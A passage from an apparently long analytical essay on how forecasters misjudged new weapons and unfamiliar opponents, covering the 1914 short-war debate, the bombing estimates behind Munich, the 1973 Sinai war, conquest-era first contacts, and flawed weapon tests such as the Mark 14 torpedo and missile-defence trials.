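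In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, European observers saw trenches, barbed wire and machine guns, but the Japanese kept attacking and won despite huge losses. Oliver Stein, in 1914-1918-Online's *Armaments and War Planning in Their Political Dimensions*, reports that this seemed to confirm the German army's belief in the offensive, but that the army also took the new firepower seriously and added heavy artillery to deal with strong defensive positions. RealClearHistory's *Japan's Opening Volley* (2018) likewise rejects the familiar story that European generals simply failed to learn from the war.

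Both lessons fitted the evidence, since attacking trenches led to very heavy losses but a government that accepted those losses could still win. Nobody had yet seen a war between two alliances of industrial states that could each replace their losses for years.

Alfred von Schlieffen, the German chief of staff, planned in 1905 to destroy the French army about forty days after mobilisation and then turn east against Russia. He assumed that Russia would remain as weak as defeat and revolution had recently left it. From about 1910, German intelligence could see that Russia was able to mobilise faster. In September 1914 the German advance failed at the Marne, and by the end of the year trenches ran from the North Sea to Switzerland.

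### The short-war illusion and its critics

Lancelot Farrar's *The Short-War Illusion* (1973) helped establish the view that leaders risked war in 1914 because they expected it to be short. Forecasts from before the war support this view, such as the French general Bonnal's 1906 prediction that less than a month of fighting would decide the next war. By the 1980s most historians accepted the thesis, along with the related idea that a "cult of the offensive" had taken hold of European armies.

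Later historians found that many planners doubted the war would be short, and *Imagined War* (Morgan-Owen, 2025) reviews the evidence by country. Joseph Joffre, the French commander, meant his opening attacks to tie down German troops while Russia advanced, and did not expect them to decide the war. In August 1914 British leaders began, with remarkably little debate, to raise a mass army that could not be ready until well into 1915, and the Admiralty ordered warships for the middle of that year. The younger Moltke, Schlieffen's successor, removed the Netherlands from the invasion plan so that Germany could import goods through it during a blockade. He would have had little need to do this if he had been sure of winning in six weeks.

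Politicians had doubts too. Mulligan (2019), in *Armageddon*, argues that political elites understood that a general war would bring revolution, chaos and impoverishment.

But Germany did not prepare for the long war that some of its generals feared. The younger Moltke wanted to build up long-term stocks, but the Prussian War Ministry blocked him. Its officials assumed modern economies were so fragile that whoever lost the early battles would give up. In France and Russia, some people thought British sea power could end the war within four months. Farrar's thesis therefore fits Germany's preparations better than it fits its leading generals' private beliefs.

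### Choosing war despite the doubt

If many leaders expected a long and terrible war, their forecast of the fighting was not the main failure. Morgan-Owen concludes that historians must explain why those leaders chose war anyway.

Historians give different reasons why German leaders risked war in 1914. Stig Förster, who questions the short-war thesis in *Dreams and Nightmares* (1999), thinks that German officers did so partly to protect their high social position, which depended on their claim that they could win wars. Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, argues that German leaders provoked the war "with eyes wide open" in order to dominate Europe. Jack Snyder, whose earlier work had helped establish the idea of a cult of the offensive, replied to Lieber in *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008). The historian Mombauer describes the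 younger Moltke as bellicose, while the Hamburg Institute for Social Research describes him as horrified when war came, and both descriptions could be true.

In December 1912 Moltke said of a future war, "the sooner, the better". The General Staff calculated that by 1917 at the latest, Russia would be too strong for Germany to have much hope of winning. A planner could believe this, expect a long war and still favour attacking. Suppose that peace is worth 0, a quick victory 50 and a long war −100, and that the chance of a quick victory is 40% now but will be only 10% in 1917. The expected value of fighting is then −40 now and −85 in 1917. Peace is better than either, so the planner should attack only if the chance that war will come later anyway is above 47%.

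The gamble therefore depended on another forecast, that war was hard to avoid. Stein finds a growing belief in the German General Staff that war was imminent and inevitable, but *And though this world, with devils filled, should threaten to undo us* describes a widespread feeling among many other Europeans that an apocalyptic war was possible but unlikely, because it would be so hard to control. The planners may have been more wrong about whether war was coming than about how long it would last.

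Italy entered the war in 1915 and Romania in 1916. Their leaders could already see how destructive it was and still decided that it was worth fighting. This is some evidence that a more accurate forecast would not have prevented war in 1914, although the latecomers could also hope that their entry would decide the outcome.

### Ivan Bloch's forecast

Ivan Bloch, a Warsaw banker, gave the most famous early description of the coming war. *Is War Now Impossible?*, the 1899 English abridgement of his six-volume work, begins with the weapons. Soldiers could now fire several bullets without reloading, hit a man a mile away and stay hidden, because the new powder made no smoke. In a simple forerunner of formal combat models, Bloch cited a calculation that 100 men in a trench could put 336 out of 400 attackers out of action as they crossed 300 yards of open ground.

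He inferred that everyone would dig in, and that food supplies and civilian endurance would decide the war. Much of this was right, but he made some large mistakes.

| Bloch's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Soldiers would fight from trenches, and the war would be long | Trenches crossed the whole Western Front, and the war lasted over four years |
| After terrible early losses, armies would give up trying to force a decision | Commanders ordered major attacks until 1918 |
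| Ammunition would not run out | Several armies were short of shells within months |
| So many officers would die that armies would turn into mobs | Most armies replaced their officers and kept fighting, though Russia's broke down in 1917 |
| The wounded would get practically no care | Medical services treated millions of men |
| Neither side could win by force of arms | Germany sought an armistice after defeats in the field, though hunger and unrest at home also weakened it |
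| Society would break up even in the victorious states | Four empires collapsed, but Britain and France survived |

Bloch also underrated the machine gun, as History Today's *The Man Who Predicted the Great War* points out, and thought soldiers would soon carry rifles of only 3 mm calibre.

Bloch used "impossible" to mean that a great war would be suicidal. Farrugia's *Failure of Imagination?* (2013) notes that his English publishers forced the book's title on him. But Bloch trusted leaders to act rationally and, according to 1914-1918-Online's *Bloch, Jan Gotlib* (2014), concluded that a war so dangerous to humanity could not break out.

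Most German officers dismissed Bloch as an amateur. Major C. E. Webber, a British critic who took Bloch's book more seriously, doubted that governments would trust their neighbours' common sense. He expected newspapers to stir up the European powers until they ignored the evidence. Bloch judged the battlefield better than most soldiers did, but Webber better understood how governments would behave.

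### Casualties per ton

British planners of the 1930s made the opposite mistake from Schlieffen's by expecting a new kind of war to be far worse than it was. Their main evidence was the German air raids of the First World War. Richard Titmuss gives the figures in *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), a volume of the British official history. About 300 tons of bombs killed 1,413 people in Britain and injured some 3,400, or roughly 16 casualties per ton. Two daylight raids on London in the summer of 1917 caused 832 casualties, or about 121 per ton.

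For attacks on crowded cities, the Air Staff adopted a rate of 50 casualties per ton and assumed that a third of them would die. As bombers improved, it raised its estimate of how much an enemy could drop. By 1937 planners expected about 600 tons a day for 60 days, which gives

600 × 60 × 50 = 1,800,000 casualties, including 600,000 deaths.

The result depended heavily on which raids they chose as the reference class.

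| Basis for the rate | Casualties per ton | Casualties from 36,000 tons |
|---|---|---|
| All raids on Britain, 1914–18 | 16 | 576,000 |
| The Air Staff's rate for cities | 50 | 1,800,000 |
| The two daylight raids on London | 121 | 4,356,000 |

The Blitz began in September 1940. In its first two months, bombs killed about 13,000 civilians in Britain and seriously injured about 19,000. German attacks, including the later flying bombs and rockets, killed about 60,000 in the whole war. Planners had expected ten times as many deaths in 60 days. Germany dropped fewer tons of bombs than they had forecast, but most of the error came from their assumption of about 17 deaths per ton, when the actual figure was about one.

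Even the First World War average, nearly five deaths per ton, was too high. The daylight raids of 1917 had caught many people in the streets with little warning. By 1940 Britain had sirens, shelters and a blackout, and many children had left the cities. Bombs were also larger, and one large bomb usually kills fewer people than several small ones of the same total weight. The planners had multiplied the expected tonnage by a past casualty rate without allowing for how people would adapt.

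Forecasters also had not observed how civilians would behave under months of bombing. In 1938 a group of psychiatrists predicted three to four million psychiatric casualties. Titmuss found no sign of anything on that scale.

The forecast affected policy before any bomb fell. During the Munich crisis of September 1938, when Hitler was demanding part of Czechoslovakia, the British government handed out about 38 million gas masks and workers dug trenches in London's parks. Neville Chamberlain, the prime minister, told his cabinet that while flying home over London he had imagined a German bomber on the same course. He had asked himself how much protection Britain could give the thousands of homes below, and felt that the country was in no position to fight. Days later he agreed to let Germany take the territory.

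Uri Bialer's *The Shadow of the Bomber* (1980) argues that fear of air attack strongly influenced British policy in the 1930s. Other factors also influenced the decision at Munich. France and some of the Dominions were reluctant to fight, and the military chiefs saw no way to save Czechoslovakia. An accurate casualty forecast might not have changed the decision.

Chamberlain avoided war in 1938 partly because his government put too much trust in an alarming, extrapolated forecast of bombing casualties. The delay gave Britain time to build modern fighters and radar stations, but it also gave Germany time to rearm, and historians still argue about which side gained more.

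Some people judged the danger better. In 1934 Winston Churchill told Parliament that a week or ten days of intensive bombing of London might kill or maim 30,000 to 40,000 people. His figure was several times too high, but far below the 300,000 casualties that the 1937 method gives for ten days. The Germans knew more about their own bombers. In September 1938 General Hellmuth Felmy, whose command would have led the attack, reported that Germany did not have the means for a war of destruction against Britain. So part of the British error came from lacking information that Germany held, and better intelligence could have corrected it. Neither side knew what months of bombing would do to a modern city.

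### Missiles in the Sinai, 1973

In 1967 Israeli tanks and aircraft defeated Egypt, Jordan and Syria in six days. Israel's army then relied even more on tanks, often without much infantry or artillery, and expected its air force to supply the missing firepower. Egypt prepared to fight that kind of force. When its troops crossed the Suez Canal on 6 October 1973, their infantry carried large numbers of Sagger missiles, which could destroy a tank from up to 3 km away. Batteries of anti-aircraft missiles covered the crossing.

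Israeli intelligence knew about both kinds of missile, and anti-aircraft missiles had shot down Israeli aircraft near the canal in 1970. The number of missiles and how well the weapons worked together surprised the Israelis. By the next morning the Israeli division on the canal had lost well over half of its roughly 290 tanks. A counterattack on 8 October failed. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in the war, around half of them in the first few days.

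Within days, Israeli tank crews worked out how to counter the Sagger anti-tank missile. An Egyptian soldier had to steer it with a joystick, through a trailing wire, for up to 25 seconds at long range. Crews posted lookouts, shouted a warning when they saw a launch, and dodged while other tanks fired at the operator. Commanders spread the method quickly and brought up artillery and infantry.

Israel took longer to overcome the anti-aircraft missiles. Its ground troops crossed the canal in mid-October and destroyed missile batteries on the far side, which let Israeli aircraft operate more freely.

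In *On Flexibility* (2011), the Israeli officer and historian Meir Finkel uses this recovery to argue that armies should put less effort into predicting the next battlefield and more into recovering from surprise. He recommends a doctrine that allows for more than one kind of war, a balanced mix of weapons and units, commanders trained to improvise, and a system for passing on lessons quickly. His case is stronger because he also examines armies that recovered slowly or not at all, including the French in 1940.

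Flexibility has limits, because an army can adapt only if it survives the first surprise. In 1973 Israel had time to adapt because the Sinai desert lay between the Egyptian army and Israeli cities, and the war lasted almost three weeks. The two sides in a nuclear war might not have that long after a first strike. Flexibility also requires some prediction, since no army can keep every kind of unit in reserve. Israeli commanders needed more infantry and artillery partly because earlier planners had expected to manage with less.

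The Egyptian planners had understood their own weapons better than the Israelis had. They chose a limited advance because they knew their army was vulnerable beyond the cover of its anti-aircraft missiles. On 14 October their political leaders ordered it forward over the objections of the chief of staff, Saad el-Shazly, and Egypt lost more than 200 tanks in a day.

### Surprise and hindsight

Historians pay more attention to these cases than to others because the results were surprising. If 30 of 100 forecasts about new weapons were badly wrong, and historians wrote about 25 of those failures but only five of the successes, five in six of the forecasts that readers saw would be failures. Readers can learn from such cases how forecasts go wrong, but cannot use them to estimate how often forecasts fail.

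Forecasters who turn out to be right also become famous after the event. The Saturday Evening Post's *H.G. Wells' Predictions of War* reprints a January 1916 article in which Wells picked Bloch as the prophet who had come out of the war with the most honour. According to Farrugia, the British military writers J. F. C. Fuller and B. H. Liddell Hart viewed Bloch more favourably after 1918, when he became useful as an example of someone whose warning generals had ignored.

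Europeans had published forecasts of the next great war for decades. If 100 forecasters each had a 3% chance of getting the main features right by luck, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would do so. Bloch deserves more credit than a lucky guesser because he reasoned from the range and speed of real weapons, but his mistakes should count too. During the war, the newspaper item *War Prophecy Comes True* quoted the writer Vernon Kellogg's observation that the famine and bankruptcy had come without any reduction in the killing.

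Hindsight makes the right clue look more obvious than it was. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred thought it had been more likely all along. They also considered different facts important depending on which outcome they had read.

Hindsight also affects how people interpret the Russo-Japanese War. Japan's losses now look like a clear warning about 1914. If the German army had won at the Marne, historians might well cite the same losses as proof that a determined attacker could beat trenches and machine guns.

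Planners in 1914 could have used a different reference class, the longer record of wars between major powers. History News Network's *The Short War Illusion* argues that, contrary to the usual account, decisive battles have not settled most of these wars since at least the 17th century. That record would have suggested a war of attrition in 1914. It was much less helpful in 1940, when France had prepared for another long war and fell in six weeks.

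## Historical cases: first meetings between societies with no shared frame

A shared strategic frame consists of the expectations that opponents have about each other's customs and aims. The general staffs of 1914 had such a frame, even though they misjudged the war they were planning. They knew that ambassadors could deliver declarations of war and go home safely, that a white flag meant a wish to talk, and that prisoners could usually expect to live. Each government also had some idea of what the others wanted.

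Bargaining models assume a shared frame, in which both sides know what they are dividing and can recognise an offer. When two societies meet for the first time, one may interpret the other's gift as tribute, or its escort as an army. They can watch and test each other, or act on whatever earlier case seems closest.

### Tenochtitlan, 1519–21

In 1519 Hernán Cortés led about 500 Spaniards to Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, a city of perhaps 250,000 people. In the familiar story, the Aztec ruler Moctezuma took Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl returning from the east and was too frightened to resist.

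Townsend (2003), in *Burying the White Gods*, finds little evidence that the Aztecs took Cortés for a god. Cortés never claimed this in his letters, the only accounts certainly written at the time by someone who was there. The most important source for the story is the Florentine Codex, a history that Aztec students compiled under a Spanish friar from the 1550s. The old men they interviewed might have fought in the war, but they could hardly have known what Moctezuma told his advisers. The students came from the families of priests and nobles, so they also had a motive to say that their elders had foreseen the disaster.

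The Aztecs called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". The word could also mean a dangerous, unpredictable being, or a person who played a god in a ceremony. Townsend points out that the Aztecs had to call the strangers something. They normally identified people by their town or their social role, and the Spaniards didn't fit into that scheme.

After the first Spanish ship appeared in 1517, Moctezuma had lookouts watch the sea. He sent painters to record Cortés's men, horses and boats, and asked priests and sages to search their books for anything about such people, but they found nothing. He offered the Spaniards yearly tribute to turn back, and apparently tried at least twice to have them killed on the road. In the end he let them into his capital. Townsend thinks Moctezuma had learned that the Spaniards won battles in open country, and feared that heavy losses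 in a fight near the capital would set off revolts among his subjects.

Cortés reported that Moctezuma welcomed him by handing over the kingdom, and that he took Moctezuma prisoner a week later. He had a legal reason to write this, because the Spanish king could annex only lands that submitted voluntarily or that Spain won in a just war. Townsend thinks the arrest came about five months later. The historian Matthew Restall also rejects the claim of surrender in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018). According to The New York Review of Books, Restall treats European accounts of the conquest as "mythistory", which draws on real records but serves a political purpose.

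The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out in 1520, killing between 400 and 600 of them. They learned to use extra-long spears against horses and to zigzag their canoes so that gunners could not take aim. They sank a captured cannon in the lake because they had no ammunition for it. Cortés retook the city in 1521 with thousands of local allies, after smallpox had swept through it. Townsend considers a Spanish victory inevitable because ships kept bringing men and weapons, which also helped keep the allies loyal. The timing of the alliances suggests that the ships did matter. But because disease and the allies also contributed to the Aztecs' defeat, nobody can say how much of it was due to their inexperience.

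### Cajamarca, 1532

Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire with precedents that his opponent lacked. Spaniards had been conquering Caribbean peoples for forty years, and seizing a ruler to govern through him was an established method. Pizarro had already held an island chief prisoner himself. The most famous precedent was Cortés's arrest of Moctezuma. If Townsend is right about when that arrest happened, the story was partly fiction, but Pizarro could still use it as a plan.

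The Inca ruler Atahualpa had never seen a European. He had just won a civil war against his brother Huascar, although Portal (2019) says he had no legitimate claim to the Inca title. Most of the evidence about what followed comes from the Spaniards, including the accounts by Xeres, Astete and colleagues in *Reports on the Discovery of Peru*. Francisco de Xeres, who wrote the main narrative, was Pizarro's secretary.

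Each leader tried to learn about the other. Pizarro's men tortured local people, who gave conflicting accounts of whether Atahualpa wanted peace. Atahualpa sent an officer who spent two days with the Spaniards. According to the *Letter to the Royal Audience of Santo Domingo* by Pizarro's brother Hernando, Atahualpa later said this officer had told him that the Christians were not warriors, that they unsaddled their horses at night, and that 200 men could beat them.

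When a chief working for Pizarro went to Atahualpa's camp and described the Spaniards' swords, horses and guns, his listeners replied that the Spaniards were few, that the horses carried no weapons and that there were only two guns. They were right about the number of cannon. Like Israeli intelligence in 1973, they knew what forces the enemy had but not what those forces could do together.

Atahualpa left the mountain passes undefended, though Hernando Pizarro thought Atahualpa's men could very easily have stopped the Spaniards there. The Spaniards reached the town of Cajamarca on 15 November. Brown University's *The Spanish Conquest* puts their number at 168. They estimated that the army camped outside the town had more than 30,000 men. Hernando Pizarro rode out and boasted to Atahualpa that ten horsemen could defeat any rebel chief for him. Atahualpa "smiled like a man who did not think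 so much of us".

The next day Pizarro hid his troops in the buildings around the town square, with orders to take Atahualpa alive. Atahualpa first said he would come armed, then tried to put off the visit until morning. When Pizarro urged him to come at once, Atahualpa left his main force outside and entered the square near sunset with five or six thousand men. They carried at most slings and small darts under their shirts. A friar handed Atahualpa a religious book. He threw it down and demanded that the Spaniards return what they had taken from his land. Pizarro's men fired the cannon and charged. In about half an hour they killed some 2,000 people and captured Atahualpa, without losing a man.

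Atahualpa had probed the strangers, but then trusted his estimate of them too much. It was reasonable by the standard of any war he knew, since his army outnumbered them by about 200 to 1. Pizarro also extrapolated with nearly everything at stake, but from cases much closer to the one he faced.

*Exploding Official Accounts of the Spanish Conquest of Peru* (Gose 2010) reviews a different reading by Gonzalo Lamana, who thinks the Incas were trying to work out whether the strangers were thieves or divine beings. In his account, they expected a sacred object to speak, and when the friar's book did not, they concluded that the strangers were thieves. Lamana attributes the Spaniards' attack more to fear than to confidence in their superiority. Gose finds this largely convincing but warns that Lamana relies on Juan de Betanzos, who wrote about twenty years later and had married into Atahualpa's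 family. Xeres had the opposite bias. He wrote on Pizarro's orders and took the hidden slings as a sign of treachery, which helped to justify the ambush.

Atahualpa learned quickly in captivity. According to Hernando Pizarro, he had Huascar killed so that the Spaniards could not restore Huascar to power. He also offered to fill a room with gold, perhaps expecting the Spaniards to take it and leave. They took the gold and executed him in 1533. The ambush contributed to the empire's fall, but so did the civil war that had divided it, the disease that had weakened it, and the many subjects who sided with the invaders.

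### Captain Cook and the problem of reading minds

In February 1779, after Hawaiians took one of his boats, the British explorer James Cook went ashore to bring their king, Kalaniʻōpuʻu, back to his ship as a hostage. Cook had used hostages on other Pacific islands to recover stolen property, but this time a crowd killed him.

Anthropologists still disagree about who the Hawaiians thought Cook was. *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins* (Borofsky 1997) sets out the dispute. Marshall Sahlins argued that the Hawaiians received Cook as a form of their god Lono, whose festival was under way when he arrived. They killed him when he returned after the festival, and Sahlins saw the killing as a kind of sequel to the ritual. Gananath Obeyesekere replied in 1992 that Europeans had invented the story of Cook the god, and that Hawaiians saw him as a chief whom they named Lono. Obeyesekere credited them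 with the same practical reasoning as Europeans. Sahlins answered that this replaced what Hawaiians actually believed with a generic "native" common sense.

Each scholar thus accused the other of imposing foreign ideas on the Hawaiians. Obeyesekere distrusted accounts written under missionary influence and looked for other possible readings, while Sahlins gathered as many sources as he could and looked for agreement among them. Borofsky notes that most reviewers did not know the Hawaiian material well enough to check the details. One reviewer, Pinney, found Sahlins persuasive but thought the questions too complex for either side to win conclusively. Lukes (2012), in *Different cultures, different rationalities?*, connects the quarrel to an older philosophical dispute over whether it is a mistake to judge another culture's beliefs by one's own standards of reason.

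Townsend's argument about Mexico does not settle the case of Hawaii, where Cook's officers kept journals at the time. Hawaiian chiefs could also have honoured Cook as Lono and still bargained hard for his iron. Similarly, an analyst can be wrong to assume that an unfamiliar opponent reasons as the analyst does, or that the opponent has an exotic way of thinking, and the few actions on record may fit both assumptions.

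### Britain and Qing China, 1793–1842

British merchants had traded on the Chinese coast for about a century when George Macartney's embassy reached the Qianlong Emperor in 1793. Both governments were used to receiving envoys, but Qing officials expected Macartney to kowtow as the bearer of tribute, and he would only kneel on one knee, as he did to his own king. He asked for more trading ports and a permanent ambassador in Beijing. The emperor refused and wrote to George III that China had no need of British goods.

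Later writers often quoted this letter as proof of Chinese complacency. The historian Henrietta Harrison has shown that the emperor was also worried about a British attack and ordered officials to strengthen the coastal defences, so his confident letter was a poor guide to what he privately thought. Macartney studied Chinese defences on his journey and concluded that a couple of British frigates could beat the whole Qing navy.

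For four decades, nothing seriously tested either view. In 1834 two British frigates forced their way past the forts below Canton, but the British envoy, Lord Napier, withdrew after Chinese officials stopped the trade. A British observer could reasonably conclude from this that the forts were weak, while a Chinese official could just as reasonably conclude that stopping trade was enough to control the British.

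In 1839 the imperial commissioner Lin Zexu confiscated more than 20,000 chests of opium from British merchants. Lin studied the British more seriously than most of his colleagues did. He had foreign newspapers translated and bought foreign guns, but he also told the emperor that British soldiers wrapped their legs so tightly that they would be helpless on land. British forces arrived in 1840, captured one coastal position after another, and forced the Qing to accept a treaty at Nanjing in August 1842. That year the Daoguang Emperor was still asking his officials whether a land route ran from England to Xinjiang, in China's far west.

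Britain already had most of the information that the Qing court lacked. Long contact had taught merchants and customs officials about tea, silver and opium, but it had given the court few chances to see British forces fight. The court relied instead on its experience of other frontiers. The historian Joseph Fletcher pointed out that its concessions to Britain resembled those it had made in the 1830s to Kokand, a small Central Asian state. Britain had gaps in its knowledge too. It occupied the island of Zhoushan as easily as it had expected, but disease then killed more than 400 of its troops there within months.

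### Greed as a rival explanation

Greed alone may not explain these wars, even though Pizarro wanted gold and land and British merchants wanted to sell opium. A greedy attacker should still prefer to get what it wants without fighting. Suppose Pizarro thought he had a 60% chance of taking the Inca empire by force, and that each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of it in a war. He should have been willing to accept half. If Atahualpa put the Spaniards' chance at 1%, he would have conceded at most 11%. If he had also put it at 60%, he would have conceded up to 70%, and a deal would have been possible. On these figures, Pizarro demanded so much because he was greedy, but they could not agree because Atahualpa misjudged the Spaniards' chances.

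Pizarro could not have safely corrected Atahualpa's misjudgement, because the ambush depended on it. If Atahualpa had understood the danger, he might have destroyed the Spaniards in the passes. Pizarro also could not have promised that no more Spaniards would come. By late December, ships had landed another 150.

The Australians who entered the New Guinea highlands in the 1930s came for gold too, but many of their first meetings were peaceful. Outsiders had thought the region almost empty. In 1930 the prospector Michael Leahy began to discover a large farming population there, which later turned out to number about a million. Leahy took a film camera on some of his journeys. Half a century later, Bob Connolly and Robin Anderson interviewed people from both sides for their film *First Contact* (1983) and a book of the same name (1987).

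Many highlanders said they had taken the strangers for the spirits of dead relatives. So people do sometimes take newcomers for supernatural beings, even if the Aztecs did not. But the highlanders then tested the idea. One man recalled that somebody hid to watch where the strangers relieved themselves, and reported that their excrement smelled like anyone else's.

The Australians were also guided by earlier encounters. Leahy became quicker to shoot after warriors from another group clubbed him in a dawn raid in 1931. His party often shot a pig in front of a crowd to show what a rifle could do, and killed people in several clashes. In many other places the party bought food and labour with seashells, which highlanders prized and had previously obtained only through long chains of trade.

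Pizarro could live off Inca storehouses, but Leahy needed willing sellers and answered, at least loosely, to a colonial government, so his greed gave him a reason to trade. The interviews have limits too, because the witnesses were recalling events from fifty years earlier and knew how colonial rule had turned out. Each of these meetings also happened only once, whereas researchers can repeat first meetings between AI agents. Still, Connolly and Anderson could compare highlanders' accounts of the shootings with Leahy's diaries, while historians of Cajamarca have no Inca account from the time to compare with Xeres's.

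## Weapon tests as a substitute for combat

When Michael Leahy shot a pig to show New Guinea highlanders what a rifle could do, he was running a simple weapon test. It worked as a warning because a bullet does much the same to a pig as to a person. A test supports an estimate of wartime performance only if it resembles battle in the ways that affect the result. The two always differ in some ways, most of them harmless, and someone has to judge which differences matter. Repeating the same test will not correct a mistaken judgement.

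### The Mark 14 torpedo

The US Navy entered the Second World War with a submarine torpedo, the Mark 14, whose exploder it had barely tested with a live warhead. The exploder was meant to sense a ship's magnetic field and explode under the keel, where one explosion could break the ship in two. The U.S. Naval Institute dates the first tests to 26 May 1926, when engineers at Newport, Rhode Island, fired two older torpedoes fitted with the device at an old submarine. One passed underneath without exploding, according to a caption to the Naval Historical Center's *Magnetic Torpedo Exploder Test*, and the other sank the submarine. Historians know of no other live test against a ship before the war. One success in two shots is compatible with a true success rate from about 1% to 99%.

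Torpedoes were expensive, and one officer recalled that they cost $10,000 or more each. According to the Destroyer History Foundation, the Navy therefore tested them with practice heads full of water. The torpedo expelled the water at the end of its run so that it floated and crews could recover it. These tests could check speed and steering but not the explosion. The practice heads were also lighter than live warheads.

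In December 1941 the submarine *Sargo* fired 13 torpedoes without a hit, according to Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss*. Other captains did nearly as badly. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood had a submarine fire unarmed torpedoes, carefully weighted to match live ones, through a fishing net strung across a bay at Albany, Western Australia. The first two, set to run at 10 feet, cut the net at 25 and 18 feet. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance rejected the result because it thought the test torpedoes were badly balanced, as the Council of American Ambassadors' *The Great Torpedo Scandal* recounts. Lockwood changed the practice heads in response and got the same result. In August the bureau accepted that the torpedo ran about 10 feet too deep. One cause was water flowing past the depth sensor, which lowered the pressure on it and made the torpedo steer down. The instrument used at Newport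 to check running depth apparently had a similar error, so its readings agreed with the torpedo's sensor.

Once torpedoes ran at the right depth, crews could see more clearly that many were exploding too early. One reason was the magnetic exploder, since the Earth's magnetic field in the western Pacific differs from the field off Rhode Island. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to disconnect the magnetic exploder.

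The remaining problem was the contact exploder, which was supposed to go off when the torpedo hit a hull. In July 1943 Dan Daspit, captain of the *Tinosa*, fired nine torpedoes at a large, stationary Japanese ship from an almost perfect position, and none exploded. Lockwood's staff then fired torpedoes at a cliff and dropped warheads without explosive from a crane onto steel. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, they found that a torpedo was more likely to fail if it struck at a right angle. In the drop tests, about seven in ten failed at that angle. The mechanism had worked in slower torpedoes, but a square hit at the Mark 14's 46 knots jammed the firing pin. Captains aimed for glancing hits until workshops fitted better pins that autumn, about 21 months after the United States entered the war.

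The faults took so long to find partly because each one hid the next. A torpedo that passes under a ship does not test its contact exploder. If, for example, 40% of torpedoes ran shallow enough, the magnetic exploder spoiled half of those, and the contact exploder failed in half of the rest, only 10% would work. Correcting the depth would raise this to 25%, and disconnecting the magnetic exploder would raise it to 50%, so half the torpedoes would still fail after two successful repairs. The Navy had combat evidence from the first month of the war, but the bureau could blame the crews' aim.

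### Missiles aimed over the Arctic

Nobody has tested an intercontinental missile on the route it would fly in a nuclear war. American test missiles fly from California to Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, whereas the wartime routes to the Soviet Union would have crossed the Arctic. *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's history of missile guidance, based largely on interviews, examines how people argued about this difference.

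A missile's guidance system measures acceleration but cannot sense gravity directly, so it needs a model of gravity along the route. An error in that model would push every missile on the route the same way. If half of all test warheads land within 200 metres of the target, a gravity error that moved the centre of the pattern by 300 metres on the Arctic route would reduce that share to about 16%. Test flights to Kwajalein would not reveal the error, however many there were. Critics raised this possibility in the early 1980s. Defenders replied that satellites and surveys had mapped gravity well enough to keep the error small. They may well have been right, but they based their case on a calculation and not on test flights over the Arctic.

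The test missiles also differed from those that would be used in combat. The Air Force took missiles from their silos for testing, but moved them to California and replaced the warheads with instruments. In 1965 it launched one from an operational silo in South Dakota with only a few seconds' fuel. Later attempts in North Dakota failed.

The United States has fired only one strategic missile with a live nuclear warhead, a Polaris launched from a submarine in May 1962. Both the missile and the warhead worked. Within a few years, engineers discovered that a safety device in that type of warhead could seize up with age, a fault that even a realistic test of a new warhead could not reveal. They estimated that up to three-quarters of one version would have failed.

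MacKenzie found that people's doubts about missile accuracy figures depended on how close they were to the work. Those who produced the figures knew the assumptions behind them and had some doubts. Officials who used the figures and supported the missile programmes had fewer. People outside the programmes, or committed to a rival weapon, had the most. MacKenzie called the dip in doubt among the middle group the "certainty trough". Senator Barry Goldwater, a supporter of bombers, was in the last group. The blog post *Mackenzie's Certainty Trough, Nuclear Missiles and "Science Abuse"* (2007) notes that he made the missiles' supposed accuracy an issue in his 1964 presidential campaign.

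MacKenzie sketched the certainty trough roughly and did not measure it, but it suggests one way that leaders could become too sure of a figure, if engineers' doubts drop out as officials pass it upwards. *Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes MacKenzie's broader question of whether any technical matters are "genuinely insulated from politics". Politics certainly influenced who believed the figures for missile accuracy, though it could not change the accuracy itself.

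### Interceptors and their targets

A missile defence system must also work against an enemy who is trying to make it fail. The only system deployed to protect the continental United States from intercontinental missiles has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Each is designed to destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) counts 11 hits in 20 tests since 1999.

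Even counting the successes requires judgement. The Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) claims 12 successes in 19 attempts but lists only 11 successful tests, probably because one test used two interceptors. Lewis and Grego (2021), in *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests*, note that the agency scored a 2006 test as a hit, but the Pentagon's test office scored it as "no kill" because the interceptor struck only a glancing blow. The most recent intercept test, in December 2023, succeeded.

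Unlike the rule of three, the exact binomial method can give a 95% interval for a record that includes failures.

| Tests counted | Hits | 95% interval for the hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 20, glancing blow scored as a miss | 11 of 20 | 32% to 77% |
| All 20, glancing blow scored as a hit | 12 of 20 | 36% to 81% |
| Newest version of the kill vehicle | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| Targets with intercontinental range | 2 of 2 | 16% to 100% |
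| Realistic decoys | None known | 0% to 100% |

The tests most like a real attack are also the fewest. Pooling all 20 tests narrows the uncertainty interval, but the result is valid only if prototypes from 1999 are a fair guide to the interceptors now in service.

The intervals also do not account for the effects of scripting. According to the American Physical Society, in every successful test the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background. The decoys were much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and engineers had programmed the interceptor to use the difference. No test has involved several attacking missiles at once. The only night launch, in December 2002, provided no evidence about performance in the dark because the kill vehicle never separated from its booster. In a 2008 test the decoys failed to deploy, but the agency still counted the test as a success.

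In a real attack, crews would fire four or five interceptors at each possible warhead. If each interceptor had an independent 55% chance of hitting, at least one of four would hit 96% of the time. But a decoy that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool the other three, so firing more interceptors helps much less against a good decoy than against random faults.

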